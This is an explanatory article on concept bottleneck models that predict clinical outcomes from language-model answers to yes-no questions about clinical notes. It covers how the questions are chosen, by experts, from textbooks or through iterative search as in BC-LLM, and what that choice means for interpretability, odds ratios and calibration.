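# Concept bottleneck models built from yes-no questions over clinical notes: how the questions are chosen and why the choice matters for interpretability

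## What is a concept bottleneck model, and how does one read a clinical note?

A concept bottleneck model predicts an outcome in two steps. It first computes the values of a short list of concepts, which are human-readable properties of the case, and then predicts the outcome from those values alone. In medicine the input is often a clinical note, the free text that clinicians write about a patient, such as a triage note, an anesthesia assessment or a discharge summary. Researchers who build these models for notes usually define each concept by a yes-no question, have a large language model answer the question for every note, and put the answers into a linear formula with one weight per question. The main attraction is that a clinician can read the whole formula in about a minute. How much the clinician learns from it depends on whether the questions are clear, whether they cover what matters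 for the outcome, and whether they are answered correctly.

Suppose an anesthesiologist writes this the day before an operation (the note is invented):

> 71-year-old man for open right hemicolectomy tomorrow. Stage 3 chronic kidney disease, last creatinine 1.9. On lisinopril. No fever. Walks two blocks.

The hospital wants to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function in the days after surgery. It asks three concept questions:

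- Does the note mention the patient having chronic kidney disease? Yes, so 1.
- Does the note mention the surgery being major or high-risk? Yes, so 1.
- Does the note mention the surgery being minimally invasive? No, so 0.

The note is now three numbers: 1, 1, 0. They are the bottleneck, because no later step can recover what they leave out, such as the man's age, his blood-pressure drug and his walking distance. Answering the question about major surgery took some judgment, since the word "major" isn't in the note. The reader has to know that an open hemicolectomy removes part of the colon through a large incision.

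### Two stages and a formula

Let x be the note. A function g maps x to a list of concept values c1, c2, ..., cK, one for each of K questions. A function f maps those values to a prediction, so the model's output is f(g(x)). (Some papers swap the letters. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), for example, uses f for the step that extracts the concepts.) Answering a concept question for a particular note is called annotation, whether a person or a language model does it. A hard answer is 0 or 1, while a soft answer can be any number between them, such as a language model's stated probability of yes.

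For clinical notes, f is usually a logistic regression:

p(y = 1) = sigmoid(b0 + b1·c1 + b2·c2 + ... + bK·cK)

Here y = 1 means that the outcome happens, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The intercept b0 is the log-odds for a patient whose answers are all no. Each coefficient bk is the change in log-odds when one answer changes from no to yes and the others stay the same. Raising e to the power of bk gives the odds ratio, the factor by which that change multiplies the odds. A soft answer of 0.5 adds half the coefficient to the log-odds.

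A question's coefficient is estimated with the other answers held fixed, so it can change when somebody adds or drops a question. Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, simulated 400 patients on heart-lung support after cardiac surgery and made chronic kidney disease more common among the older ones. Kidney disease had an odds ratio for death of 2.03 when it was the only variable in the formula. The ratio fell to 1.42 when age, sex and the reason for the support were added, because kidney disease had been standing in for age.

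### What Koh and colleagues introduced

Models that first predict human-chosen concepts and then use them to predict the output existed before 2020, for tasks such as recognizing faces and animals, but neural networks that went straight from input to output had become more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea, named it, and showed how to turn any such network into a bottleneck model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still starts from the same two stages.

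The recipe needs training examples with three parts: the input x, the outcome y, and an annotation of every concept. In the medical test of Koh and colleagues the inputs were about 36,000 knee x-rays, the outcome was a grade of arthritis severity, and the ten concepts were features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which radiologists had already graded. The researchers compared three ways of fitting the two stages:

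- Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits f from the annotated concepts to the outcome.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to whatever g puts out, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimizing the error on the outcome plus λ times the error on the concepts. With a small λ, the concept values can drift away from their names if the drift helps the prediction.

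On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error on a severity scale from 0 to 3 was 0.418 with sequential or joint training and 0.435 with independent training, against 0.441 for a standard network with no concepts. Accuracy did fall on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts. The standard network got 17.5% of the birds wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the sequential and independent models about 24%. The knee result probably overstates how well the method would work in medicine generally. Radiologists use those same ten features to assign the severity grade, so the concept list was close to complete by construction, whereas nobody has such a list for kidney injury after surgery.

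The paper's third contribution is intervention: a user can correct a wrong concept value, and the model recomputes the prediction. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with their true values, the error dropped from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a very small λ, correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse, because the number in the slot for bone spurs no longer measured bone spurs. Corrections also helped less when f was linear, as it is in most models for clinical notes, than when f was a small neural network. The researchers could not explain this difference.

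An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the patient's condition. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore lists correcting a predicted concept and editing the raw input as separate operations. If the language model overlooked the kidney disease in the invented note, the anesthesiologist can change that 0 to a 1 and get a better prediction. But she can't use the coefficient for minimally invasive (keyhole) surgery to infer how much the man would benefit if the surgeon switched to it. Surgeons choose keyhole operations partly based on how sick the patient is, so the coefficient reflects both that choice and any effect of the technique.

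Annotating every concept for every training example is expensive, so for notes, g is now typically a language model prompted with the questions and the text. Researchers fit f to the model's answers without training g, so the procedure closely resembles sequential training.

### Words, embeddings or answers

*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) compares three other ways to turn a note into numbers. Each feeds the same kind of linear formula, but they differ in what an auditor finds when inspecting the model.

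With word counts, the formula has one input for each word in a vocabulary, up to 30,000 in these experiments. An auditor can look up the weight on "kidney", but the count for "kidney" is the same in "kidney disease" and "no kidney disease". The total weight is also spread over thousands of words, so the largest weights give a poor idea of what drives a prediction.

A dense neural embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a language network computes from the text. The network that McInerney and colleagues describe produces 768 numbers. Each number gets a weight, and the auditor can print all 768, but none of them has a name, so the auditor cannot tell from the printout which facts about the patient affected the prediction.

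With yes-no answers there were between 10 and 105 inputs, each the answer to a question written in English. An auditor can multiply each answer by its coefficient to see how much it raised or lowered a given prediction. The radiologist on the team did this for a chest x-ray report where the model's prediction of edema (fluid in the lungs) contradicted the reference label. The largest contributions came from questions about fluid and filling in the air sacs. Those answers matched the report, although such findings more often point to pneumonia. The radiologist then reread the report and concluded that the model was right and the label was wrong.

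In these tests, the yes-no models were easier to read but predicted less well than models using 30,000 word counts or a fine-tuned neural network. When the researchers cut the vocabulary to 100 words, though, the soft yes-no answers predicted better on every task, so much of the gap seems to come from the number of inputs. The language model, Flan-T5, was also small enough to run on a single graphics card and weak by 2026 standards.

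### Why medicine already likes short scores

Clinicians were using short lists of weighted findings long before anyone used a language model to fill them in. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) cites SOFA, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, and PECARN, a rule for deciding which children with head injuries need a CT scan. A doctor can calculate such a score at the bedside, experts can check every item, and a hospital can change an item that does not suit its patients.

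Pneumonia has both a long risk score and a short one, so the two can be compared. The review *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* describes an Australian survey in which only 12% of respiratory physicians and 35% of emergency physicians regularly used the long Pneumonia Severity Index, although national guidelines recommended it. Most of the physicians surveyed could not estimate a patient's score accurately, and they did better with the simpler CURB-65. As the review notes, a computer can calculate the score, which removes one argument for a short one, but a short score still has fewer inputs to collect and understand.

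Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, heard that wish repeatedly when they interviewed 22 clinicians about a calculator of surgical risk for patients with cirrhosis. The clinicians wanted few inputs, a result in under a minute, and variables that matched how they already thought about risk. One complained about the ASA class, an anesthesiologist's grade of overall fitness, because a doctor from another specialty has to look up whether the patient is "really a two or three", and two doctors may enter different grades. The sample is small and 15 of the 22 were liver specialists, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common these views are. The same complaint applies to yes-no questions, which can be short and familiar but still ambiguous.

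### A worked example

Feng and colleagues published a ten-question model of kidney injury after general surgery. The three questions asked about the invented note above come from that model, where each question also includes examples. Their coefficients are 1.05 for chronic kidney disease, 0.91 for major or high-risk surgery, and −0.74 for minimally invasive surgery.

| Questions with the answer yes | Sum of coefficients | Odds relative to a patient with no to all ten |
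|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| Major surgery | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Minimally invasive surgery | −0.74 | 0.48 |
| Chronic kidney disease and major surgery | 1.96 | 7.1 |

If the other seven answers for the man with the hemicolectomy are no, his log-odds are 1.05 + 0.91 = 1.96 higher than those of a patient with no to everything, so his odds are exp(1.96), or about 7.1, times as high. Compared with a patient whose only yes is minimally invasive surgery, his log-odds are 1.96 − (−0.74) = 2.70 higher, so his odds are exp(2.70), or about 14.9, times as high. Anyone with the table and a calculator can repeat this, which is an advantage over using 768 unnamed numbers.

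The 7.1 multiplies the odds, so the risk rises by a smaller factor. If a patient whose answers are all no has a 2% risk, multiplying the odds by 7.1 raises the risk to 12.7%, or 6.3 times as much. If that patient has a 10% risk, it rises to 44%, only 4.4 times as much. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* puts the limit for treating odds ratios as risk ratios at an incidence of about 10%, but with an odds ratio this large, the two differ noticeably at lower incidences.

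We can't calculate the man's actual risk from the published tables, because they leave out the intercept. Even with the intercept, we would need to correct the result, because Feng and colleagues fitted the model to 800 patients who developed kidney injury and 800 who did not, while in practice between 2% and 25% of surgical patients develop it. Without a correction for the 50-50 mix, the model will put the average risk at around one half.

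Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2022), in *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness*, go through the algebra. Suppose a study includes a fraction π1 of all patients with the outcome and a fraction π0 of all patients without it, chosen at random within each group. For any given set of answers, the odds inside the study are the true odds times π1/π0. Taking logarithms turns that factor into an added constant, ln(π1/π0), which changes the intercept but not the coefficients. With equal numbers of cases and controls and a true incidence of 10%, π1/π0 is 9 and the intercept is too high by 2.2. The excess is 3.9 at an incidence of 2% and 1.1 at 25%. A hospital that knows its own incidence can subtract the excess from the intercept.

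This result depends on the formula having the right form. If kidney disease raises the odds more before major surgery than before minor surgery, a plain sum of coefficients is wrong, and then, as *Local case-control sampling* (2013) explains, the fitted slopes also depend on the ratio of cases to controls. The 7.1 is best taken as a rough estimate for other reasons too. The fitting method (a lasso penalty) pulls coefficients toward zero, and the published table gives no margins of error for them. Age is not among the ten questions, so the 1.05 for chronic kidney disease may include some of the effect of being old, as in the simulated heart patients.

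The AUC, the number that papers on these models usually report first, reflects none of this. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so it depends only on the order of the predictions; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer that has an AUC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, a woman who almost certainly has cancer would appear to need no advanced surgery, yet the AUC would still be 0.91. A wrong intercept doesn't change the AUC either, because it moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Van Calster and colleagues therefore advise reporting a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed ones, next to the AUC.

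### The part that nobody can read

The worked example covers only f, which a reader can inspect completely because it consists of ten coefficients, an intercept (if reported) and addition. The other stage, g, is a language model, and nobody can trace in comparable detail how it got from "open right hemicolectomy" to a yes for major surgery. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that inference for the features in their own system "remains opaque". In their extreme example, a model could predict hospital deaths from the single question "Is the patient at risk of death?" Its formula would be easy to read, but all the reasoning a reader wanted to see would be hidden in how the language model answered the question.

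Feng and colleagues call their models "fully interpretable", which is true of the formula but only partly true of the answers fed into it. A person can check an answer without understanding how the language model produced it, as long as the question is about something visible in the note, and the team built a web page that shows the answers note by note for this purpose. But checking any answer means opening the note, and the kidney model uses 16,000 answers, ten for each of 1,600 patients. The team also proposes that clinicians answer the ten questions themselves during a patient's visit, without a language model. Each new prediction would then be readable from end to end, but the coefficients would still come from the language model's answers. A doctor who defines "major surgery" differently from the language model would be giving the formula a different variable under the same name.

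## How do experts and textbooks supply the questions?

The simplest way to get a concept vocabulary is to choose it before fitting a model. An expert lists the findings that ought to matter, or a researcher copies them from a book, and the regression is used only to estimate the weights. Every question then has a known source and a clinical meaning. Because the outcome data are not used to choose the questions, no question can be on the list merely because it fit those data by chance. However, the model cannot use any finding that the expert or book left out.

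### A radiologist writes 105 questions

CHiLL, the system that McInerney and colleagues built in 2023, was an early demonstration of this approach. Its main test was to decide which of 12 labels, including edema, pneumonia, fracture and "no finding", applied to each chest x-ray report. The radiologist on the team wrote the yes-no questions a radiologist would ask to sort the reports, which gave 105 features.

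Some of the questions are plain, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" Others, about Kerley B lines or a bat wing opacity, mean little to people outside radiology, but a radiologist can check the answers against the report. A few are very broad, such as "Is this patient normal?", which is hard to tell apart from the label "no finding". However, the researchers left the labels consolidation and pleural effusion out of their results, because the radiologist wanted both as questions and predicting a label from a question about that same label would have proved nothing.

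For three other tasks, the researchers took the ten most common diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and put each code's description into the template "Does this mean the patient has ...?" They used the answers to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital (using notes from the first 48 hours), and groups of diagnoses that they call phenotypes. Using more than ten codes did not noticeably help. They also added two questions of their own, on whether the patient has a chronic illness and whether the condition is life-threatening. A practical advantage of questions made from codes is that each patient's recorded codes can serve as an answer key.

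The team ran Flan-T5 on its own hardware to answer the questions, so no patient record had to go to an outside company. Each answer was a number from 0 to 1, because hard yes-or-no answers led to worse predictions. The software split each note into chunks of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used up to four of them. It ran every question on each chunk and kept the highest answer to each question. If three chunks give 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for "Does this patient have a pleural effusion?", the value for the whole note is 0.9.

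Taking the maximum makes sense for a finding that a clinician mentions once, but less so for "Does this patient have clear lungs?", where one unremarkable chunk can produce a yes for a patient whose pneumonia appears in the next. Anything after the fourth chunk is lost, which hardly matters for an x-ray report but could for a long discharge summary.

The x-ray questions had no answer key, so the radiologist annotated 50 of the test reports. Flan-T5 did much better against these annotations than it had against the diagnosis codes. McInerney and colleagues suspect that the codes partly explain the gap, because hospitals record them unreliably and a correct reading of the note can count as an error. Fifty reports is a small sample for 105 questions, though. Some findings never occurred in it, so the researchers could not calculate an AUC for them, and the rarest findings went largely unchecked.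 Although a specialist had written the questions for this one kind of report, the radiologist noticed while annotating that they left out many features that would probably have improved the predictions.

### How well the answers predicted

The table gives the AUC for each task. Clinical BERT is the fine-tuned neural network, and in the last row Flan-T5 predicts the outcome directly, without the concepts.

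| Input to the prediction | Phenotypes | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft answers to the questions | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Reference diagnosis codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | not available |
| 100 word counts | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| 30,000 word counts | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
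| Flan-T5 asked directly | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

The reference codes predict phenotypes much better than the answers do, but the phenotypes are themselves derived from diagnosis codes. The answers predict deaths in hospital better than the codes do, partly because of the two added questions, which raised the AUC from 0.752 to 0.806, and "Is the condition life-threatening?" is close to asking whether the patient will die. A researcher who considers only accuracy has little reason to avoid questions that restate the outcome. In *Paging Dr. GPT*, for example, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025) dropped their questions about individual organ systems because three general ones, including "What is the patient's risk of death?", predicted equally well.

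The gap on the x-ray labels, 0.889 against 0.952 and 0.991, probably exaggerates how much predictive performance is lost by using a question list. A program called CheXpert assigned the labels from the text of the reports, which often state the label outright. A word-count model can use the word "pneumothorax" directly, whereas most of the radiologist's questions are about signs of a pneumothorax. Word counts have no such shortcut for a future outcome such as readmission. The gap between the question list and the 30,000 word counts was about the same size for readmission (0.626 against 0.694), but none of the methods predicted it well.

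### Do the coefficients match medical judgment?

McInerney and colleagues also tested whether the fitted weights made clinical sense. For each of the 105 questions, the radiologist had marked which of the 12 labels a yes should support. The researchers then ranked the questions by coefficient for each label and compared the ranking with the radiologist's marks. AUC here means the chance that a question the radiologist linked to the label has a larger coefficient than one the radiologist didn't.

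The average over the 12 labels was 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no relation, so the coefficients agree with the radiologist more often than chance would produce. But the question with the largest coefficient was among the radiologist's picks for only five of the 12 labels, a precision at 1 of 0.42.

The results for single labels are less reliable than they look. Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and central chest) scored a perfect 1.00, but the radiologist had linked only one question to it. Lung opacity scored 0.29, far worse than chance, and the radiologist had linked only two questions to it, about blood and about fluid in the air sacs. The vocabulary also has questions about hazy, lobar and bilateral opacity, but large coefficients on these counted against the model, even though a hazy opacity in the lung is a lung opacity. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that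 the marks were "not necessarily exhaustive", so the 0.29 may reflect missing marks more than poor coefficients. The average of 0.67 has the same weakness because it measures agreement with the same incomplete marks.

For that reason, the radiologist also reviewed the coefficients after the model was fitted. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, most of the 15 largest looked right, but the one for "apical lucency" did not. Apical lucency is a dark area at the top of the lung that suggests a pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. A pneumothorax can cause atelectasis, so a yes should raise the predicted chance of atelectasis, but the coefficient was negative.

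The researchers guess that the coefficient reflects how radiologists write. A pneumothorax is urgent, and a radiologist who has found one may not look for atelectasis or may leave it out of the report. Signs of pneumothorax would then go with fewer mentions of atelectasis in the reports, even though the two conditions tend to occur together in patients. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. The vocabulary also asks about a collapsed lung and other signs of pneumothorax, and this much overlap between questions can change a coefficient's sign even if radiologists have no such reporting habit.

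Wrong answers can produce odd coefficients too. Hardening of the coronary arteries was among the top predictors of readmission when Flan-T5 supplied the answers but not when the researchers used the recorded codes, and they suspect that Flan-T5 misread the notes. In another case, the coefficient for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) was negative, even though the radiologist had listed consolidation as a sign of pneumonia. Flan-T5 had correctly found consolidation in a report of pneumonia, and the model had correctly predicted pneumonia. A reader who knows the medicine can see that something is wrong in each case, but can't tell what from the coefficient alone.

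### Taking the questions from a textbook

In *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering*, Kashyap, Rao and colleagues (2025) took their questions from a textbook instead of a radiologist. They gave GPT-4 the paragraphs headed "Clinical Features" from the dementia chapter of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* and told it to rewrite each description as an exhaustive list of statements about a patient. Many statements contained several findings, so they used a second prompt to split them. For example, "The patient exhibits agitation, restlessness, wandering, and dis-inhibition" became four statements with one finding each. The split makes the later model easier to read, because a yes to the combined statement would not show which of the four findings the patient has, and its single coefficient would combine the effects of all four.

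This produced 294 different candidates, which the team reviewed by hand. Some were nonsense, such as "The patient exhibits thalamus," because every candidate had been forced into one sentence pattern. Others were too vague without the surrounding page, so the team changed "inconsistency in test performance," for example, to inconsistency on the MMSE, a short standard test of memory and thinking. After cutting and rewording, the team kept 254.

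GPT-4 then judged whether each statement could be inferred from each note, with a definition of the finding (also written by GPT-4) in the prompt, which came to 1.9 million pairs of note and statement. It could answer yes, no or uncertain, so these are not strictly yes-no questions. The notes were discharge summaries from 7,450 admissions in MIMIC-III, and the task was to assign one of four labels:

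- no dementia (3,500 admissions)
- Alzheimer's dementia (1,087)
- vascular dementia, which results from damage to the brain's blood supply (213)
- other dementia (2,650)

The team first deleted "dementia", "alzheimer's" and similar terms from the notes. A logistic regression on the 254 answers classified 72% of the test cases correctly. A baseline logistic regression on the words, word pairs and word triples in the notes got 64% right. In a second baseline, GPT-4 read each note and picked a label without any training examples, and it got 48% right.

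Beating GPT-4's 0.48 means very little, since answering "no dementia" every time would give about 0.47. GPT-4 also had to choose from options that included plain "dementia" beside the two named types, using notes that lacked the most telling words. The comparison with the word model is more informative. However, the test set had only about 370 notes, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, and only around 11 of those notes would be vascular cases.

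The control group is a bigger problem because it evidently included newborns. "Infant" and "birth" were among the words that the baseline weighted most heavily toward "no dementia". Newborns are easy to tell from elderly patients with dementia, even without textbook knowledge. All three methods had these easy cases, so they don't explain the concept model's lead, but they make 0.72 a poor guide to how well the model would separate patients whom a doctor might confuse. Kashyap and colleagues also see room for improvement on Alzheimer's and vascular dementia.

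A neurologist would expect many of the top-weighted findings. Infarcts (areas of dead tissue) in several arterial territories and a history of risk factors for hardened arteries pointed to vascular dementia. The word model's top terms for Alzheimer's included "he", "but" and "died", along with the more relevant "aricept", an Alzheimer's drug.

But the strongest predictor of vascular dementia was a yes to "memory loss that may be less prominent than in Alzheimer's disease". The textbook phrase compares two groups of patients, so it has no clear answer as a question about one patient's discharge summary. GPT-4 may well have answered it by first judging whether the patient had Alzheimer's, which is what the model is meant to predict. The textbook chapter also supplied poor concentration as a feature of dementia, yet a yes counted toward "no dementia". It is hard to say why, because the 254 findings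 overlap.

The chapter also limits what information the model can use. A section on clinical features describes symptoms and signs, so the vocabulary leaves out demographics and lifestyle. Kashyap and colleagues list this omission among the study's limitations. Age is the obvious omission when the task is to recognize dementia.

### Findings that nobody writes down

A textbook describes what a doctor can find by examining and testing a patient, whereas a clinical note records only what somebody found and thought worth writing down. *LLM-MINE* (Shao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search hospital discharge notes for two lists of findings. The first list came from earlier research and included standard dementia tests and biomarkers. The second, which the team drew up after consulting dementia experts, covered problems with memory, language, planning, orientation and behavior.

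The standard tests rarely appeared. Among 1,000 notes of patients with dementia, the language model found the MMSE in 34, the Clinical Dementia Rating (a severity scale) in 7, and the protein tau, a marker of Alzheimer's disease, in 22. A coefficient for a question about one of these tests would be estimated from very few patients. For nearly everyone else, a no would mean that nobody did the test or nobody mentioned it, not that the result was normal.

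The second list did much better. The researchers grouped patients by their answers, without using the diagnoses, and measured how well the groups matched the presence of cognitive impairment on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second list scored 0.277 and the first scored 0.052. The second list is also longer, with 27 findings against 10, so the difference can't be attributed to the experts alone. Some of its answers also look wrong. The language model found missed appointments in 799 of 1,000 notes from patients with no cognitive diagnosis, which seems far too high.

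Driving problems appeared in fewer notes as the disease got worse, from 222 in the group without impairment to 193 of 992 with mild impairment and 113 of 1,000 with dementia. Shao and colleagues think this is because people with severe dementia no longer drive, so their notes no longer mention driving. A regression could then give driving problems a negative coefficient, and a reader might mistake them for a good sign.

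Ordinary symptoms go unrecorded as well. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* covers nine findings that researchers chose in advance as candidate predictors for patients who saw their family doctor with a lower respiratory infection. In a sample of 2,000 such patients, doctors' notes left out sputum in 73.8% of cases and cough in 23.2%. When doctors did mention cough, they recorded it as present 98.2% of the time, so its absence from a note is not good evidence that the patient had no cough.

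This problem is especially clear with questionnaires, which are designed to have every item answered. In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) had language models mark which of the nine symptoms on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, appeared in Reddit posts, then converted the count into a severity label. In posts from mental-health communities, the two strongest models found an average of 2.3 of the nine symptoms. They marked nearly all the others "unclear" rather than absent.

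Even with cutoffs fitted to labeled data, the count missed 36 of the 50 severe posts with one of these models and 49 with the other. When Chen asked the same models for the severity directly, they missed 17 and 9, although they also rated many milder posts as severe. A further test indicated that the problem was the counting, not the symptoms themselves. These results may not carry over to a bottleneck model built on clinical notes, because a regression can weight the symptoms differently and a Reddit post isn't a clinical note. But a cutoff of five symptoms assumes that somebody asked about all nine, and most notes don't show that anyone did.

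### Borrowing from scores, guidelines and ontologies

Researchers can avoid asking about unrecorded findings by reusing a list already tried on similar notes. Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, took 16 signs and symptoms from their own earlier model for appendicitis. They had annotated these by hand from emergency reports at a Dutch hospital, so they knew that the reports contained these findings and that the findings helped the prediction.

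A small language model running locally did the annotation. On 68 test patients, the appendicitis model reached an AUC of 0.911 with the language model's answers, compared with 0.917 and 0.924 with the answers of two emergency physicians. The AUC was 0.871 with a simpler prompt that omitted, among other things, explanations of abbreviations and symptoms. Both prompts used the same 16 items, so even a well-tested list needs careful wording. Half of the items, such as the location of the pain, allow more than two answers. The final model is a set of decision trees, so it has no list of coefficients to read.

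Clinical guidelines provide the rules as well as the questions. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), a language model reads the patient's record and fills in the conditions in a guideline, and a fixed program then follows the guideline's branches to a decision. The same conditions always lead to the same decision, and there are no coefficients to estimate. The questions cover every condition in the guideline, but a risk factor missing from the guideline can't affect the result.

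Converting such documents takes human work, as converting the textbook chapter did. In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, Kim and Wang (2025) used a language model to translate diagnostic manuals into logical rules. They found that experts still had to check and correct the rules to keep them faithful to the manuals.

Ontologies, which are standardized catalogs of medical terms, contain far more concepts than a readable formula can hold, which is the opposite of the problem with a short expert list. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (2026) describes a system that extracts findings from the text and matches them to standard terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalog of the abnormalities seen in disease. A separate model, trained on examples, then ranks the terms by how much they help with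 the diagnosis, so the ranking comes from data rather than from the ontology.

### What a year of expert work bought

Writing a good list can take a long time. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of cancer doctors and data scientists who spent about a year defining features to predict whether prostate cancer would return and extracting them by hand from the notes. Many of the features were measurements, such as the percentage of each biopsy sample that contained cancer, rather than yes-no answers.

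The researchers tested several sets of features in a logistic regression. The AUC was 0.691 with only basic data such as age and blood test results. Adding the doctors' features raised it to 0.771 when people extracted the values and to 0.732 when a language model did, so part of the gain depended on the extraction method. Features that a group of language-model agents proposed from the notes, without a list from the doctors, gave an AUC of 0.761.

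The study had 147 patients, and the cancer came back in only 11 of them. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 random splits of the data, but every split drew on the same 11 recurrences, so the repetition can't show whether the ranking would hold in other patients. We can't tell from these results which list is better, but the agents' list was not clearly worse and took none of the doctors' time.

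## How does a language model search for the questions?

A language model can write a hundred candidate questions in seconds. Finding out which of them predict the outcome takes much more computation, because the model has to answer each question for every training note. A fixed list of W questions requires n·W answers for n notes. The dementia statements from the textbook required 1.9 million answers, and a hospital with 1,600 notes and 1,000 candidate questions would need 1.6 million before it could fit its first formula.

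Even a list of 1,000 questions may lack the right one, because a topic can be divided up in endless ways. Questions about smoking alone could cover whether the patient smokes now, has ever smoked, has quit, is trying to quit, or uses any addictive substance. The answers differ for some patients, and nobody knows in advance which version predicts best at a given hospital. Researchers have therefore built systems in which the language model proposes a few questions, a program tests them on the data, and the results guide the next proposals.

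### Asking once

In one-shot brainstorming, the language model writes the whole list of questions at once, without a search, and a regression weights them. Feng and colleagues compared such a list with HACHI, the system that produced their ten-question kidney model. They asked OpenEvidence, an AI platform for physicians, for possible predictors and got 30 questions. These gave an AUC of 0.70, against 0.73 for HACHI's ten. On patients from a later period, the gap was wider, at 0.67 against 0.76.

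So a language model can write a fairly good list of questions from general medical knowledge alone. The list can also make some use of the data, if the researchers first show the model which words are associated with the outcome. But the model writes the list only once, so a question that turns out to be useless or to duplicate another is not replaced with a better one.

### Adding questions to fix errors

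*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's mistakes to find the next concept. In its example, two restaurant reviewers both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars and complains about a short menu, while the other gives five and praises the choice of dishes. If the only concepts are food quality and atmosphere, both reviews get the same values, so the formula must predict the same rating for both. A language model given the two reviews together can propose "menu variety" as a new concept.

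The Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts and searches for them in 30 rounds. In each round, the program collects training examples that have similar concept values but large prediction errors, and puts them in a prompt with the list of existing concepts. The language model writes a new concept, and a second prompt fixes problems such as ambiguous wording. The program then refits the formula and keeps the concept if it improves predictions on 100 randomly chosen training examples by more than a set threshold. Across 12 datasets, half of them about sentiment, the system roughly matched GPT-4 prompted with a few examples but did worse than a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

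*ClinStructor* (2025), which proposes a way to turn clinical text into structured features, objects that all this retraining takes a lot of computation and that the tests used only about 250 examples per dataset. It instead extracts every relevant feature in a single step, which takes less computation but gives up the feedback from errors.

The more serious problem for clinical notes is that a prompt has room for only a few of them (the ones in the kidney study averaged about 2,000 tokens each), and a few misclassified patients are a poor guide to what the formula lacks. Suppose 100 surgical patients have the same answers to every question, and each has a true risk of 10%. About ten will develop kidney injury, and a model that predicts no injury for all 100 will be wrong about those ten. A language model asked to explain what sets the ten notes apart will probably propose a difference, even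 if the outcomes differed only by chance. The 100 examples used to decide whether to keep the concept come from the same training data, so they are a weak safeguard. A concept is also never removed once it is added, even if a later one makes it redundant.

### The BC-LLM loop

BC-LLM is designed to fix these problems. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes the method. A team with some of the same members later simplified it for HACHI. The user sets the number of questions, K, and the program repeatedly tries to replace one question at a time. In an invented example, a kidney model with K = 3 currently has questions about chronic kidney disease, major surgery and obesity.

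1. **Extract keyphrases.** Before the loop begins, the language model reads each note once and lists short descriptors, with synonyms and broader terms. A keyphrase such as "diabetes" isn't yet a concept, because it does not define what counts as a yes. "Does the patient currently have diabetes?" does. A regression on the keyphrases shows which ones predict the outcome, and the language model turns those into the first K questions.
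2. **Drop one question.** Here the program removes the one about obesity.
3. **Find what the others miss.** The program fits a logistic regression to the answers to the two remaining questions and all the keyphrases together. A penalty shrinks the weights of the keyphrases but not those of the questions, so a keyphrase does well only if it adds something. "Renal failure" would probably gain little weight, because the question about kidney disease covers it. "Sepsis" and "IV antibiotics" might come out on top.
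4. **Propose replacements.** The language model sees the remaining questions and the top keyphrases. It writes about ten candidates, such as "Does the note mention the patient having an active infection?", and gives each a probability of being the right choice.
5. **Annotate.** The language model answers all ten candidates for every note, with one query per note.
6. **Accept or reject.** The program picks one candidate and either puts it in the empty place or restores the question about obesity. It then moves on to the next question.

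The keyphrases condense hundreds of notes into a ranked list that fits in a prompt, so the language model can use information from all the notes without rereading them. The ranking reflects patterns across patients, whereas the error-driven method relies on a handful of cases. However, the keyphrases may leave out information from the notes. If the language model never lists how far patients can walk, the regression can't include walking distance in the ranking. The language model could then propose a question about it only from general knowledge.

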